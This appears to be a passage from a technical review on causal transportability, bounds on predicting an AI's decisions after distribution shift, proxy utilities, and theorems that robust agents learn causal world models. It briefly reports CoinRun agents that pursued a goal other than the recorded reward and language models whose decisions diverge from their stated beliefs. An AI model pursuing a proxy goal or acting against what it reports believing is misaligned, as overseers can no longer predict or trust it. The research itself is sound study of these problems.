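In the example, $p$ is 0.4, so the right side is 1.5. Recovery rates can't differ by more than 1, so no results could have ruled out a treatment. The same is true whenever half the training patients or fewer had the new blood pressure. The actual recovery rates at $Z=1$ were 100 percent for treatment 1 and 50 percent for treatment 0. With those rates, the observer could have ruled out treatment 0 if more than two thirds of the training patients had been at $Z=1$. If 80 percent had been, treatment 1 would have been ahead by at least 0.2.

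Additional inputs can make the AI harder to predict. Suppose it also sees a feature that half the patients at $Z=1$ have, and that these patients recover at the same rates as the rest. Without a diagram, the observer has to allow that fixing blood pressure could change how common the feature is and which patients have it. For patients with the feature, the lower limit on treatment 1's advantage then falls from −0.4 to about −0.63.

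### When only the location of the change is known

The second drug is an unusually well-specified change because its effect on blood pressure is known. A selection node shows only where a mechanism may have changed. Bellot and colleagues' Theorem 3 shows that if an agent knows only which mechanisms changed, every preference gap from −1 to 1 is possible, so the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever the training data were.

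For example, suppose the AI takes the news of a change to mean that blood pressure is reversed in every patient in the five groups, so that groups 1 and 4 now have $Z=0$ and groups 2, 3 and 5 have $Z=1$. Nobody has seen any of these patients treated at their new level. An internal model can therefore fit the training record perfectly whether it predicts that everyone now recovers on treatment 0 and no one on treatment 1, or the opposite. When the second drug fixed blood pressure at 1, groups 1 and 4 kept their known outcomes, which limited the range, but here no outcome is known.

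The theorem concerns what the observer can prove, so Bellot and colleagues' limits include every model that fits, however odd. The limits therefore allow for a reversal, even though an observer might reasonably consider it improbable. Bellot and colleagues list the absence of probabilities as a possible limitation of their work.

At first sight, the theorem seems to contradict the two-city example, where age had a selection node and the effect of the treatment was still transportable. The difference is that Theorem 3 assumes no diagram. Its proof relies on a hidden trait that influences both blood pressure and recovery, and lets the new blood pressure depend on that trait. Suppose a diagram rules out any such common cause. The recovery rates at each level of blood pressure then carry over:

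| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with $Z=1$ | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Patients with $Z=0$ | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Treatment 1 is now better in any population where some patients have $Z=1$, and the observer needn't know how many. The selection node is in the same place as before, but the missing arrows elsewhere in the diagram determine which treatment is better. The observer can use this to predict the AI's decision only if the AI's internal model also fits the diagram, which is a separate assumption that doesn't follow from the diagram being true.

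### Information that narrows the range

Sometimes the observer and the AI both know how common each blood pressure is at the new hospital. In Bellot and colleagues' example, the new patients are older, and 90 percent of them have $Z=1$, compared with 40 percent in training. Take 100 such patients. If all of them had $Z=1$, treatment 1 would cure at least 40 and fail at most 60. Of the 90 who really have $Z=1$, it therefore cures at least 30. Treatment 0 would cure at most 80 of the 100, and so at most 80 of the 90. Among patients with $Z=1$, this gives

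$$\Delta(1,0) \ge \frac{30}{90} - \frac{80}{90} \approx -0.56$$

For the opposite comparison, Bellot and colleagues' Theorem 4 gives −1, which provides no information. The calculation allows up to 100 cures among 90 patients, and capping the cures at 90 improves the result to −0.89. The theorem has a sign error in the main text, but the version in the appendix is correct. The AI's decision still can't be predicted, but knowing the frequencies recovers some of the information lost in Theorem 3. If all the new patients had $Z=1$, the limits would return to −0.4 and −0.8.

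Training in several environments also helps the observer predict the AI's decision, provided the AI is grounded in all of them. Suppose the shift will fix both blood pressure and salt intake. If 60 percent of training patients already have the new blood pressure and, independently, 60 percent have the new salt intake, only 36 percent have both. If a second training hospital already fixes every patient's salt intake at the new level, 60 percent of its patients match the new conditions, so the share with unknown outcomes falls from 64 to 40 percent. The observer may take the lower limit for one treatment from one hospital and the upper limit for the other treatment from a different hospital. Bellot and colleagues prove that the range from several such environments is never wider than the range from the original one.

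The most effective help comes from causal structure, even when it is incomplete. Suppose the hidden trait affects blood pressure and kidney function $W$, and affects recovery only through these two. Among patients with the same kidney function, recovery at $Z=1$ is then the same whether they had that blood pressure anyway or the second drug gave it to them. The value of a treatment is an average of known recovery rates:

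$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[Y \mid do(a), do(z)] = \sum_w \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(a), z, w]\; \hat P(w \mid do(a), do(z))$$

Only the weights are uncertain, because the second drug may change kidney function. In an invented example, half the training patients at $Z=1$ have good kidneys. Treatment 0 cures 60 percent of those with good kidneys and 40 percent of those with poor ones, while treatment 1 cures everyone at $Z=1$. After the shift, the share with good kidneys is between 20 and 80 percent, so the value of treatment 0 is between 0.44 and 0.56, while the value of treatment 1 is still 1.0. The smallest possible gap between the two values rises from −0.4 to 0.44, so the observer can rule out treatment 0.

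*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) presents a systematic way to do such calculations for a given selection diagram. It replaces the hidden variables with a finite list of response types, like the five groups of patients, and requires the types' probabilities to match wherever the diagram shows that two environments share a mechanism. A computer can then search for the highest and lowest values of the quantity in question.

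### A proxy utility widens it

So far, we have assumed that the observer knows what the AI is trying to maximize. The CoinRun agents show that this assumption can be wrong, since they had learned to pursue something other than the recorded reward. Bellot and colleagues therefore consider an AI with its own measure of health, $Y^*$. They assume that, for each treatment and blood pressure, when a patient recovers in training, the AI's measure also indicates health with probability at least $\alpha$.

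If $\alpha = 0.9$, the 40 percent of patients known to recover on treatment 1 guarantee a value of only $0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.36$. The AI may also count patients as healthy when they haven't recovered, so treatment 0 could be worth as much as 1. The limits become

$$
\begin{aligned}
\Delta(1,0) &\ge 0.9 \times 0.4 - 1 = -0.64 \\
\Delta(0,1) &\ge 0.9 \times 0.2 - 1 = -0.82
\end{aligned}
$$

With $\alpha = 0$, both fall to −1. The observer only needs to know how $Y$ and $Y^*$ are related in training, because the calculation allows for any relation between them elsewhere.

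These limits show, as Bellot and colleagues argue, that an observer can still say something about an AI with a proxy goal. But neither $\alpha$ nor the probability it multiplies can exceed 1, so the limit is never above zero, and no training record could rule out a decision on this assumption alone. The observer would also have to assume that the AI rarely counts sick patients as healthy. If it does so at most 10 percent of the time, the limit of −0.64 rises to −0.46, and with better coverage it could become positive.

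### Whether a trained network fits the description

There is some direct evidence that networks can act on internal predictions. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examined a network that plays ordinary Sokoban and has no built-in planner. The researchers found plans in its internal activity that predicted the long-term effects of moves, and changing these plans changed what the agent did. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) also argues that sufficiently general agents must have learned a predictive model, a result that belongs with the next case.

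*World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that when an agent performs poorly on some set of goals, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same policy performs well. So even if the agent has a model, an observer cannot identify every part of it from the policy alone.

Tests give mixed evidence on whether language models choose like the agents in the theory. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes. A single utility ranking for each model and topic predicted 94 percent of the choices held back for testing. But the paper's subtitle refers to a "utility-behavior gap", so a ranking obtained from such questions may poorly predict what a model does.

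Asking a medical AI what it believes might make its decisions easier to predict. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models act on their stated beliefs in four medical tasks. The models gave the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, decided whether to diagnose it, exclude it or defer. If the stated probability contained everything the model was acting on, also knowing its decision would not help predict who was ill. In all 16 combinations of model and task, knowing the decision helped. It reduced the error in predicting illness by about 5 or 6 percent on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15 percent for the smaller Llama-4 Scout. Decisions mostly moved in the right direction as the stated probability rose, with one clear exception among the 16 combinations. These results suggest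 that the stronger models come fairly close to acting on their stated beliefs, at least on tasks like these, but none of the tests involved a changed environment.

Bellot and colleagues show how to relax their assumptions. If the internal model's training probabilities may be off by up to 0.1, the limits of −0.4 and −0.8 fall to −0.6 and −0.9. (They report −0.55 and −0.88, the lowest values in a random sample of possible models.) If the AI only roughly maximizes utility, the observer can require a decision to be worse by some margin before ruling it out. In the case with 80 percent coverage, the guaranteed lead of 0.2 would be enough for a margin of 0.1 but not for one of 0.25.

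These adjustments still assume that all the agent's choices come from one utility and one model. In CoinRun, the critic valued the end wall while the actor ran straight through it, so it is hard to say what utility that agent was maximizing. Bellot and colleagues also note that their framework excludes feedback loops, and that developers may train an AI never to take harmful actions, regardless of those actions' expected utility.

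The theorems also assume that the AI knows about the change and works out its decision afresh. A network with fixed weights, whose inputs don't mention the second drug, will respond to the same inputs as it did in training. If it always gave treatment 1 in training, it will still do so after the shift, and an observer can predict this without a theory of its beliefs. The theorems' limits on prediction matter for agents that can take in new information about their situation, such as a language model that reads about the second drug in the patient's notes.

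### Why the Sokoban criterion gives a firmer answer

For some changes, Li and colleagues could guarantee that the best decision rule stays the same, while Bellot and colleagues often can't rule out any decision, because the two results start from different knowledge. For the Sokoban criterion, Li and colleagues assume the true diagram of the game and compare policies that are optimal in the real training game and the real full game. The agent's beliefs don't matter there, because an optimal policy is by definition the right response to the actual environment. Bellot and colleagues' observer has no diagram, and their agent is optimal only according to its own model, which may be wrong as soon as the environment changes.

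In the medical example, the AI sees each patient's blood pressure $Z$, and a selection node $S$ points to $Z$. If the diagram has no hidden trait that affects both blood pressure and recovery $Y$, the change passes the Sokoban test, and treatment 1 remains the best choice for patients with $Z=1$. If the diagram includes such a trait $U$, blood pressure is a collider on the path $S \to Z \leftarrow U \to Y$, so the change fails the test. Li and colleagues' theorem then guarantees no more about the AI's decision than Theorem 3 does.

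## Agents that adapt to every shift, and what they must have learned

Bellot and colleagues' observer saw the medical AI in only one hospital or a few, and often couldn't rule out any decision it might make in the next one. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an observer who could watch an agent choose well in every changed version of its environment could reconstruct the environment's causal model from the agent's choices. They start from an agent that copes with change and work out what it must have learned, whereas transportability theory starts from a causal diagram and works out what carries over.

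One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. The doctor has to make good decisions there without first experimenting on patients. To do this in every such ward, the doctor must know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another.

### The theorems

The agent makes one decision, possibly after observing some variables, and receives a reward $R$ between 0 and 1. The reward depends on the decision and on the environment's variables, some of which the agent may never see.

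A local intervention replaces a variable's value $v$ with $f(v)$, where the function $f$ ignores all other variables. It might fix blood pressure at 1, swap 0 and 1, or move an object in a game three squares to the left. A mixture applies one of several local interventions at random, with set probabilities. For each mixture $\sigma$, the agent supplies a policy $\pi_\sigma$. Suppose its regret is never more than $\delta$:

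$$\mathbb{E}_\sigma[R \mid \pi_\sigma] \;\ge\; \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\sigma[R \mid \pi] - \delta \quad \text{for every mixture } \sigma$$

For almost all environments, these policies then determine an approximate causal model, with probabilities $P'$ that satisfy

$$|P'(v \mid \text{direct causes of } v) - P(v \mid \text{direct causes of } v)| \;\le\; \gamma(\delta)$$

The error limit $\gamma(\delta)$ is zero when regret is zero and grows linearly with regret when regret is small. The model's diagram may omit arrows for weak effects, but it contains no false ones.

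The theorem has two main conditions. The agent's decision must not affect any variable that affects the reward, and no single policy may be optimal for every distribution of the environment's variables (otherwise the agent could ignore all shifts). The observer must also know the list of variables and the reward function. "Almost all" excludes finely balanced environments. For example, if a variable $X$ changes only the spread of $Y$, and the expected reward depends only on the average of $Y$, the best decision is the same whatever happens to $X$, so the agent needn't know about $X$.

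The converse also holds. Anyone with a causal model that includes all common causes can calculate the best policy for every soft intervention and any reward that depends on the model's variables. If the model's probabilities are slightly wrong, regret grows linearly with the error. An agent that adapts to every shift while pursuing one reward has therefore learned enough, in principle, to pursue any other reward in the same environment.

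### Reading a probability from a change of action

A small example shows how choices can reveal probabilities. A program gives every patient on a ward either drug 0 or drug 1. Each patient carries bacterial strain $W$, which is 0 or 1, and recovers exactly when the drug's number matches the strain. Whether a patient took an antibiotic earlier ($B=1$ if so) influences which strain they carry. The program sees neither $B$ nor $W$, but somebody tells it how each new ward differs from the original one.

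```
B → W → R ← A
```

If nobody on the ward took the earlier antibiotic, 70 percent of patients carry strain 0, so the program chooses drug 0. The observer doesn't know the 70 percent and wants to find it. They describe a series of wards to the program in which a share $q$ of patients are like this and the rest all carry strain 1. Drug 0 cures $0.7q$ of the patients on such a ward, and drug 1 cures $1 - 0.7q$. The two are equal at

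$$q_{\text{crit}} = \frac{1}{2 \times 0.7} = \frac{5}{7}$$

The program gives drug 1 below this value and drug 0 above it. (A summary of the proof in Richens and Everitt's appendix reverses the two actions.) When the observer sees the program switch at $5/7$, they can calculate the unknown probability as $1/(2 \times 5/7) = 0.7$. The probabilities for the two values of $B$ come from a worked example in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025).

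The observer can repeat this for other wards. When the program prefers drug 1 at the start, the remaining patients must all carry strain 0 instead.

| Patients in the share $q$ | Program switches at | Share with strain 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody took the earlier antibiotic | 5/7 | 0.7 |
| Everybody took it | 5/9 | 0.1 |
| Same as the original ward | 5/6 | 0.4 |

Setting $B$ changes the strain, so $B$ affects $W$, and $W$ can't also affect $B$ because a causal diagram has no cycles. If $b$ is the share of patients on the original ward who did not take the earlier antibiotic, then $0.7b + 0.1(1-b) = 0.4$, so $b = 0.5$. This step requires that $B$ and $W$ have no hidden common cause, which follows from Richens and Everitt's assumption that the list of variables includes all common causes. The observer now has the complete model without having seen any patient's strain or medical history. In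 larger diagrams, the proof starts with the variables that directly affect the reward and works back through their causes in the same way.

The observer's estimates are less precise when the agent is imperfect. If the program's regret can be as high as 0.05, it could switch anywhere between $q = 0.68$ and $q = 0.75$, so the observer's estimate of the 70 percent could be anywhere from 67 to 74 percent. Doubling the regret roughly doubles the error. If the earlier antibiotic had changed the share with strain 0 only from 70 to 68 percent, the observer couldn't distinguish its effect from the program's mistakes and would leave out the arrow. Errors in a model affect decisions similarly. Someone who mistook the 70 percent for 66 percent would switch at $q = 0.76$ and lose at most 0.06 per patient.

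The program could be just a table listing the better drug for each ward, and the table would still contain the 70 percent, as the point where its entries change. *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, therefore objects to the phrase "world model" in the paper's title. It argues that the theorems concern only behaviour, and that the agent may not use a model when it decides, even if an observer can reconstruct one.

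### A thousand random environments

Richens and Everitt tested a version of this procedure on 1,000 environments, each with two hidden binary variables and two actions for the agent to choose between. They randomized the probabilities, the reward function and the direction of the arrow between the hidden variables. To simulate an imperfect agent, they had it take the best action unless the other action also met the regret limit, in which case it chose between the two at random.

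The procedure found the correct direction of the arrow in about 90 percent of environments when regret was limited to 30 percent of the difference between the two actions' expected rewards before the shift. Guessing would be correct in 50 percent. Errors in the estimated probabilities appeared to grow more slowly than regret.

So an observer can recover causal structure even from fairly suboptimal agents, at least in environments this small. But these agents were not trained, so the simulation only tests how well an observer can extract a model from an agent that already adapts to every shift, not whether training would produce such an agent.

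### What the theorem requires of the agent

The agent needs to know which shift has occurred. The program in the example receives no information about its patients, so without a description of the ward it would have to follow the same policy everywhere. If it always gave drug 0, it would cure nobody on a ward where every patient carries strain 1. Richens and Everitt reply that adapting to an announced shift is easier than adapting to an unannounced one, so any knowledge required for the first is also required for the second. This is right, but it doesn't explain how an agent would find out about a shift. The Alignment Forum post compares the announcement to a sense organ located outside the world's causal graph. A network with fixed weights and no information about the change usually can't meet the theorem's condition.

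The set of shifts is also very large. It includes every mixture of local interventions on every relevant variable, even hidden ones, and the agent must cope with losing some of its inputs. In the example, the observer relied on wards where all patients carry the same strain, and such wards may never exist. Richens and Everitt expect that agents which adapt to fewer shifts will still reveal some causal knowledge, but their theorem doesn't quantify how much.

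The theorem implies that an agent without a good causal model must do badly under at least one shift in this set. Engineers can't tell from the theorem which shift that is, or whether the agent will ever encounter it. Richens and Everitt list moving objects in a game as an example of a local intervention, and the CoinRun agent failed under this kind of change.

The condition that decisions must not affect the environment excludes ordinary reinforcement learning. The drug in the example changes whether patients recover but not which strain they carry. Similarly, a program that labels images doesn't change the images. But a delivery robot's actions determine where it will be at the next step. Richens and Everitt expected the theorem to extend to such cases, because the condition mainly simplifies their proofs.

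### Extensions to sequential tasks

In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove that agents that adapt to shifts must have learned a causal model even if their actions affect the environment. An earlier workshop paper, the source of the probabilities above, gives an algorithm for this case. It requires that the agent be exactly optimal and that the observer already know which variables the action directly affects and how.

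The paper also requires that no action be best for every fixed value of the other variables that directly affect the reward. Its introductory example seems to break this rule. An agent controls a sprinkler and receives a reward for wet grass, minus a penalty for using the sprinkler. If we hold the wetness of the grass fixed, turning the sprinkler on only incurs the penalty, so leaving it off is always at least as good. Many reinforcement learning tasks have this form, because an action often brings an immediate penalty and increases the reward only by changing the state.

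Ceriscioli and Mohan apply the algorithm to partially observable tasks by looking at two consecutive steps. They treat the first action, chosen by a fixed policy, as part of the environment, and study how the agent chooses the second action to maximize the reward at that step. This approach can reveal how the state changes from one step to the next, but it doesn't cover an agent that gives up reward now to earn more later, as the Sokoban player does when it waits for the box to turn yellow.

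Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, do study long-term planning, but they change the agent's goals and leave the environment alone. Their agent sees the full state and can pursue goals made of up to $n$ subgoals in sequence. For every such goal, its probability of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. The observer can then estimate every transition probability $P$ from the agent's policy, with an error of at most

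$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method is again to look for the point where the agent switches its choice. For example, the observer offers a robot a choice between two goals, skidding on at most $k$ of its next 100 fast turns or on more than $k$. If the robot switches from the second goal to the first when $k$ reaches about 30, it skids on about 30 percent of fast turns.

With $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.075 for a transition that happens half the time and at most 0.015 for one that happens 1 percent of the time. The second bound is larger than the probability itself, so the agent may not have learned that this transition can happen. Agents that optimize only for the next step need not have learned any transition probabilities. In a test with 20 states and five actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, but the observer could still recover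 the probabilities with a low average error.

Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. Suppose wet floors and warning signs always appear at the same step in a robot's warehouse. The robot can plan for any goal without knowing which causes the other. But if somebody removes the signs, the robot needs to know that the floor will stay wet.

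Several later papers weaken the assumptions about the agent. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, lets the agent choose randomly and requires low regret only on average over a set of test goals. If the agent sees only part of the state, the observer can't generally recover the hidden transition probabilities, because different hidden dynamics can produce the same observations. But the agent's memory must distinguish between histories that lead to clearly different predictions on those tests. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) also narrows the goals the agent must handle to choices between two alternatives. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, use repeated restarts to test what an agent predicts when it sees only part of the state.

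Conversely, *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) shows how an agent with a causal model can plan over many steps when it doesn't know which shift has occurred. The agent tracks the probability of each combination of state and shift, and standard planning methods still apply.

These extensions establish a good deal about agents that pursue many goals in one environment. They also show that a causal model is useful to agents that pursue long-term reward in changing environments, but they don't show that such agents must have one. The necessity results cover either new goals or, in the workshop algorithm, immediate rewards.

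### Can other assumptions replace a causal diagram?

Transportability theorists had already shown when causal knowledge suffices to transfer a result, and that their algorithms fail only when no formula exists. Richens and Everitt argue in an appendix that these results don't imply that every agent needs causal knowledge to adapt. The transport criteria are exact if all of a researcher's prior assumptions are about the causal diagram and its probabilities. But deep networks have other tendencies, called inductive biases, such as treating an object the same way wherever it appears in an image. In many real tasks, these might be enough to find a good policy without any causal knowledge. It would therefore be circular to argue that agents need causal knowledge by assuming that they can use only causal assumptions.

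Two earlier cases support this. Some CoinRun agents headed for the coin in places that the theorem on safe changes didn't cover. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim's program reused subtraction where an ordinary selection diagram would not have justified it, so causal theorists rely on assumptions beyond the diagram too.

Causal theorists reply that an inductive bias is itself an assumption, and that without some assumption nobody can guarantee anything about a new environment. This is in line with Pearl and Bareinboim's point about background knowledge. Richens and Everitt accept much of this, since they describe transfer learning as containing a hidden causal discovery problem. The research group Causal Incentives states in its 2024 slides that an agent can't generalize if it can't learn the causal model.

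A made-up example shows why the reply is correct about guarantees. Half the patients have a disease, half have a raised blood marker, and 80 percent have both or neither. Treating a patient earns a reward of 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise, minus 0.6 in either case. A program that observes only the marker learns to treat patients in whom it is raised. The program is then deployed at a hospital where a new drug raises the marker in every patient.

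| | Share with the disease | Value of treating | Value of not treating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The marker causes the disease | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| The disease causes the marker | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0 |

Both explanations fit the training records perfectly. If the program treats a share $t$ of patients, its regret is $0.2(1-t)$ under the first explanation and $0.1t$ under the second. The best compromise is $t = 2/3$, which has a regret of 0.067 either way. No training method can guarantee lower regret from these records alone, however large the network. A network's inductive bias may lead it to the right answer, but the same network would give the wrong answer if the other explanation were true. Data from a hospital where doctors had cured the disease by other means could help, because a fall in marker levels there would show that the second explanation is correct.

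The reply doesn't show that the extra assumption must take the form of a causal diagram, or that a network will fail whenever a transport test fails. The test can fail because of a model that is very unlike the real world, and a policy can have low regret even if nobody can calculate its value.

Richens and Everitt's theorem limits how far other biases can replace causal knowledge. If those biases enable an agent to adapt to every shift in the large set, its policies will contain a causal model, whatever the training method. An agent that faces only a few kinds of change can manage with less causal knowledge. The delivery robot that sees whether the floor is wet needs to know which speed is better on each kind of floor, but not that rain comes in through the loading doors.

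## The cases compared: estimated effects and optimized policies

In each of the seven cases, something learned in one environment has to hold in another. The researchers wanted different things to carry over, though, and their conditions leave different questions open:

| Case | Mechanism marked | Meant to carry over | Condition | What the condition leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs in Boston | Blood pressure and anti-diabetic prescriptions | Each action's expected reward, or limits on it | Each factor comes from a source that shares it | Rewards with a changed factor, which need new trials |
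| Coloured Sokoban | Whatever the designer alters | The best decision rule | The action and its inputs d-separate the change from later rewards | Inputs that the two optimal policies don't share |
| Dosing in a new hospital | The blood marker | The relation between inputs and reward | The chosen inputs d-separate the environment from the reward | Whether the next hospital differs in a new way |
| Influenza records | Lung disease, drug response and doctors' habits | The value of every policy | As in Boston, with instruments or proxies to remove confounding | Whether the instruments are valid |
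| CoinRun | The coin's starting position | The pursuit of the coin | As in Sokoban, and met | Which of many high-scoring networks training produces |
| Medical AI | Blood pressure | An observer's prediction of the decision | One decision is worse in every model that fits the record | The decision itself, if too few training patients match the new conditions |
| Agents that adapt to every shift | Any variable that matters for the reward | Low regret | The agent's policies contain an approximate causal model | Agents that face only a few kinds of shift |

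Only the Boston and influenza cases use transportability in its original sense, which is using a formula to compute an effect from data. The other cases concern policies that somebody has optimized or will optimize, and the theory fits these less well.

### Choosing well without knowing the effects

A transport formula returns a number, but a decision needs only the ranking of the actions. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021), in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, separate these two targets for a choice between treating a person and not treating them. Write $Y_1$ and $Y_0$ for the outcomes with and without treatment, and $z$ for what we know about the person. The effect and the best decision are

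$$\tau(z) = \mathbb{E}[Y_1 - Y_0 \mid z], \qquad a^*(z) = 1 \text{ if } \tau(z) > \delta, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

where $\delta$ is the smallest effect that justifies the cost of treatment. Suppose the true effect is 3 points and $\delta$ is 1 point. An estimate of 10 leads to the right decision, while an estimate of 0.5 leads to the wrong one, although 0.5 is much closer to the truth.

For the same reason, confounded records can be more useful than a clean experiment. In a version with invented numbers, a small randomized experiment gives an unbiased estimate with a standard error of 2. This estimate falls below 1, and so leads to the wrong decision, 16 percent of the time. A large set of confounded records gives a standard error of only 0.5, and the size of the bias determines how often it misleads:

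| Average estimate from the records (true effect: 3) | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 84% |
| 1.5 | 16% |
| 2.0 | 2% |
| 4.0 | almost none |

With unlimited records, the decision would always be wrong in the first row and always right in the others, although none of the four estimates would reach 3.

Fernández-Loría and Provost also tested a model that doesn't estimate effects. The advertising company Criteo had shown an advertisement to a random 85 percent of about 14 million users. One decision tree estimated how much the advertisement changed each kind of user's chance of converting, for instance by buying something. A second tree learned only from users who hadn't seen the advertisement, and predicted who would convert without it. For any given cost, targeting the users with the highest scores from the second tree worked at least as well as targeting those with the highest scores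 from the first. This can happen when the people who are likely to buy anyway are also the ones the advertisement influences most.

Even with a lot of data, a model trained to choose treatments can do better than one trained to estimate effects. Fernández-Loría and Provost cite a project on Spotify playlists where this happened with more than half a billion observations.

They note that the same argument applies when the error comes from a difference between training and deployment, so transport criteria can be stricter than necessary. Suppose an unknown share $d$ of the parcels in the delivery robot's new warehouse arrive damaged, and a damaged parcel never counts as a success. This multiplies every success rate by $1-d$. The reward needs a selection node, so the transport formula can't give the value of any policy, and the change also fails the Sokoban test. But the better speed on each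 kind of floor is the same for every $d$ below 1. A selection diagram can't express this, because a selection node allows a mechanism to change in any way.

Causal assumptions are still necessary. In the clinic example at the start, the wrong treatment ranked first in the physicians' records, and nothing in the records revealed the error. Anyone who relies on a ranking of biased estimates needs a reason to believe that the bias hasn't reversed the order. Bounds like those in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* can provide that reason even when the exact effects are unknown.

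In tasks with several steps, the sizes of effects matter again. Suppose a robot can deliver a nearby parcel worth 0.5, or drive to a distant one worth 1 with a penalty of 0.3 for the trip. Going to the distant parcel is better, since it earns 0.7. If every parcel loses half its value and the penalty stays the same, the distant trip earns 0.2 and the nearby delivery earns 0.25. The best first move has changed, even though the distant parcel is still worth more than the nearby one.

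### Many policies and rewards fit the same training

An effect has one true value, but many policies usually fit the same training data, and engineers get only one of them. Machine learning researchers call this underspecification, as in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020).

*When is Transfer Learning Possible?* (Phan, Brantley et al., 2024) gives a small example. An outcome is the sum of two inputs, $x_1 + x_2$, and in training the second input is always twice the first. A program that learns the rule $2x_1 + 0.5x_2$ makes no errors there, because both rules equal $3x_1$. In a new environment with inputs 2 and 1, the learned rule gives 4.5 instead of 3. The outcome's mechanism is the same in both environments, so the diagram correctly implies that the true rule carries over, but the program never learned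 that rule.

Phan and colleagues' remedy is to keep every rule that fits and narrow the set with each new environment. Engineers can do the same with policies. For the robot whose training floors were all dry, every policy that drives fast on a dry floor fits. If the engineers know the success rates on wet floors from other trips, they can conclude that any such policy will succeed on 62 to 83 percent of trips in the new warehouse. Where a trained network falls within this range depends on its inductive biases. When the inputs are camera images, nobody can list all the policies that fit, so engineers have to rely on tests in varied conditions or on training methods, such as those for CoinRun, that seek out informative conditions.

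The goal itself can also be underspecified. When engineers can't write down a reward function, they sometimes learn one from human behaviour and then train an agent to maximize it. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which reward functions each kind of data leaves possible. Suppose the reward $r(z, a, z')$ may depend on the state, the action and the next state. An expert who plans well cares only about the average over next states, so the expert's choices can't distinguish $r$ from any learned reward $\hat r$ for which

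$$\sum_{z'} P(z' \mid z, a)\, \hat r(z, a, z') = \sum_{z'} P(z' \mid z, a)\, r(z, a, z')$$

An example needs only two possible next states. A parcel either stays upright or tips over, and the robot can drive fast or slowly:

| | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fast trip, parcel stays upright | 1 | 0 |
| Fast trip, parcel tips over | 0 | 1 |
| Slow trip, parcel stays upright | 0.4 | 0.4 |

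On the training floor, half of all fast trips tip the parcel over, and slow trips never do. A fast trip is then worth 0.5 under both the true reward and the learned reward, so an expert drives fast and the learned reward looks correct. On the smoother floor of the new warehouse, 90 percent of fast trips tip the parcel, so a fast trip is worth 0.1 under the true reward but 0.9 under the learned one. An agent that maximizes the learned reward will keep driving fast, even if it trains in the new warehouse.

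The learned reward could have been wrong by any amount. If it assigns $t$ to a tipped parcel and $1-t$ to an upright one, a fast trip is worth 0.5 in training whatever $t$ is, but $0.1 + 0.8t$ on the new floor. Skalse and colleagues prove the general result in Theorem 4.2: wherever the transition probabilities change, for any choice of action values, some reward function fits the training data and produces those values. The selection diagram for this example correctly has a node on the transition and none on the reward, because the true reward function is the same in both warehouses. The diagram doesn't show the learned reward function, which is separate from the true one.

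Other kinds of ambiguity are harmless. For any function $\Phi$ of the state, adding $\gamma\Phi(z') - \Phi(z)$ to every reward leaves the best policies unchanged in every environment, where $\gamma$ is the factor by which the agent discounts each later step. This is because the additions cancel over a whole run except for $-\Phi$ of the first state, which no policy can influence.

One way to reduce the harmful kind is to have people compare short runs, such as one in which the parcel stays upright and one in which it tips. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited such comparisons determine the reward of every transition possible in training, if people's mistakes follow a particular statistical pattern. The rewards of transitions that become possible only at deployment remain unknown.

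Engineers can also reduce the ambiguity by collecting data in several environments. Suppose they learn that a fast trip averages a reward of 0.8 on another floor, where only 20 percent of fast trips tip the parcel. The only rewards that give 0.5 on one floor and 0.8 on the other are 1 for an upright parcel and 0 for a tipped one. With $k$ possible next states, this calculation needs $k$ sufficiently different environments, and more if the engineers see only the expert's choices and not the average rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that earlier researchers showed that combining environments reduces the ambiguity.

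Theorem 4.2 also depends on letting the reward vary with the next state. If engineers let the reward depend only on the current state and the action, this ambiguity disappears. But in the parcel example they would then assign a reward of 0.5 to a fast trip on any floor, and the agent would still drive fast on the smooth floor.

### The policy as a mechanism that training produces

The selection diagram of the reinforcement learning loop doesn't show where the policy came from. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses mechanised causal graphs, which add a node for each variable's mechanism and arrows between mechanisms that influence one another.

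In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and goes left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Write $A$ for the mouse's choice, $X$ for its position and $R$ for whether it gets the cheese:

```
Variables:     A → X → R
Mechanisms:    M_A → A        M_X → X        M_R → R
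Learning:      M_X → M_A      M_R → M_A
```

$M_A$ is the mouse's decision rule, $M_X$ describes the ice and $M_R$ describes where the cheese tends to be. The arrows in the last line mean that the mouse would have learned a different rule on different ice or with the cheese elsewhere.

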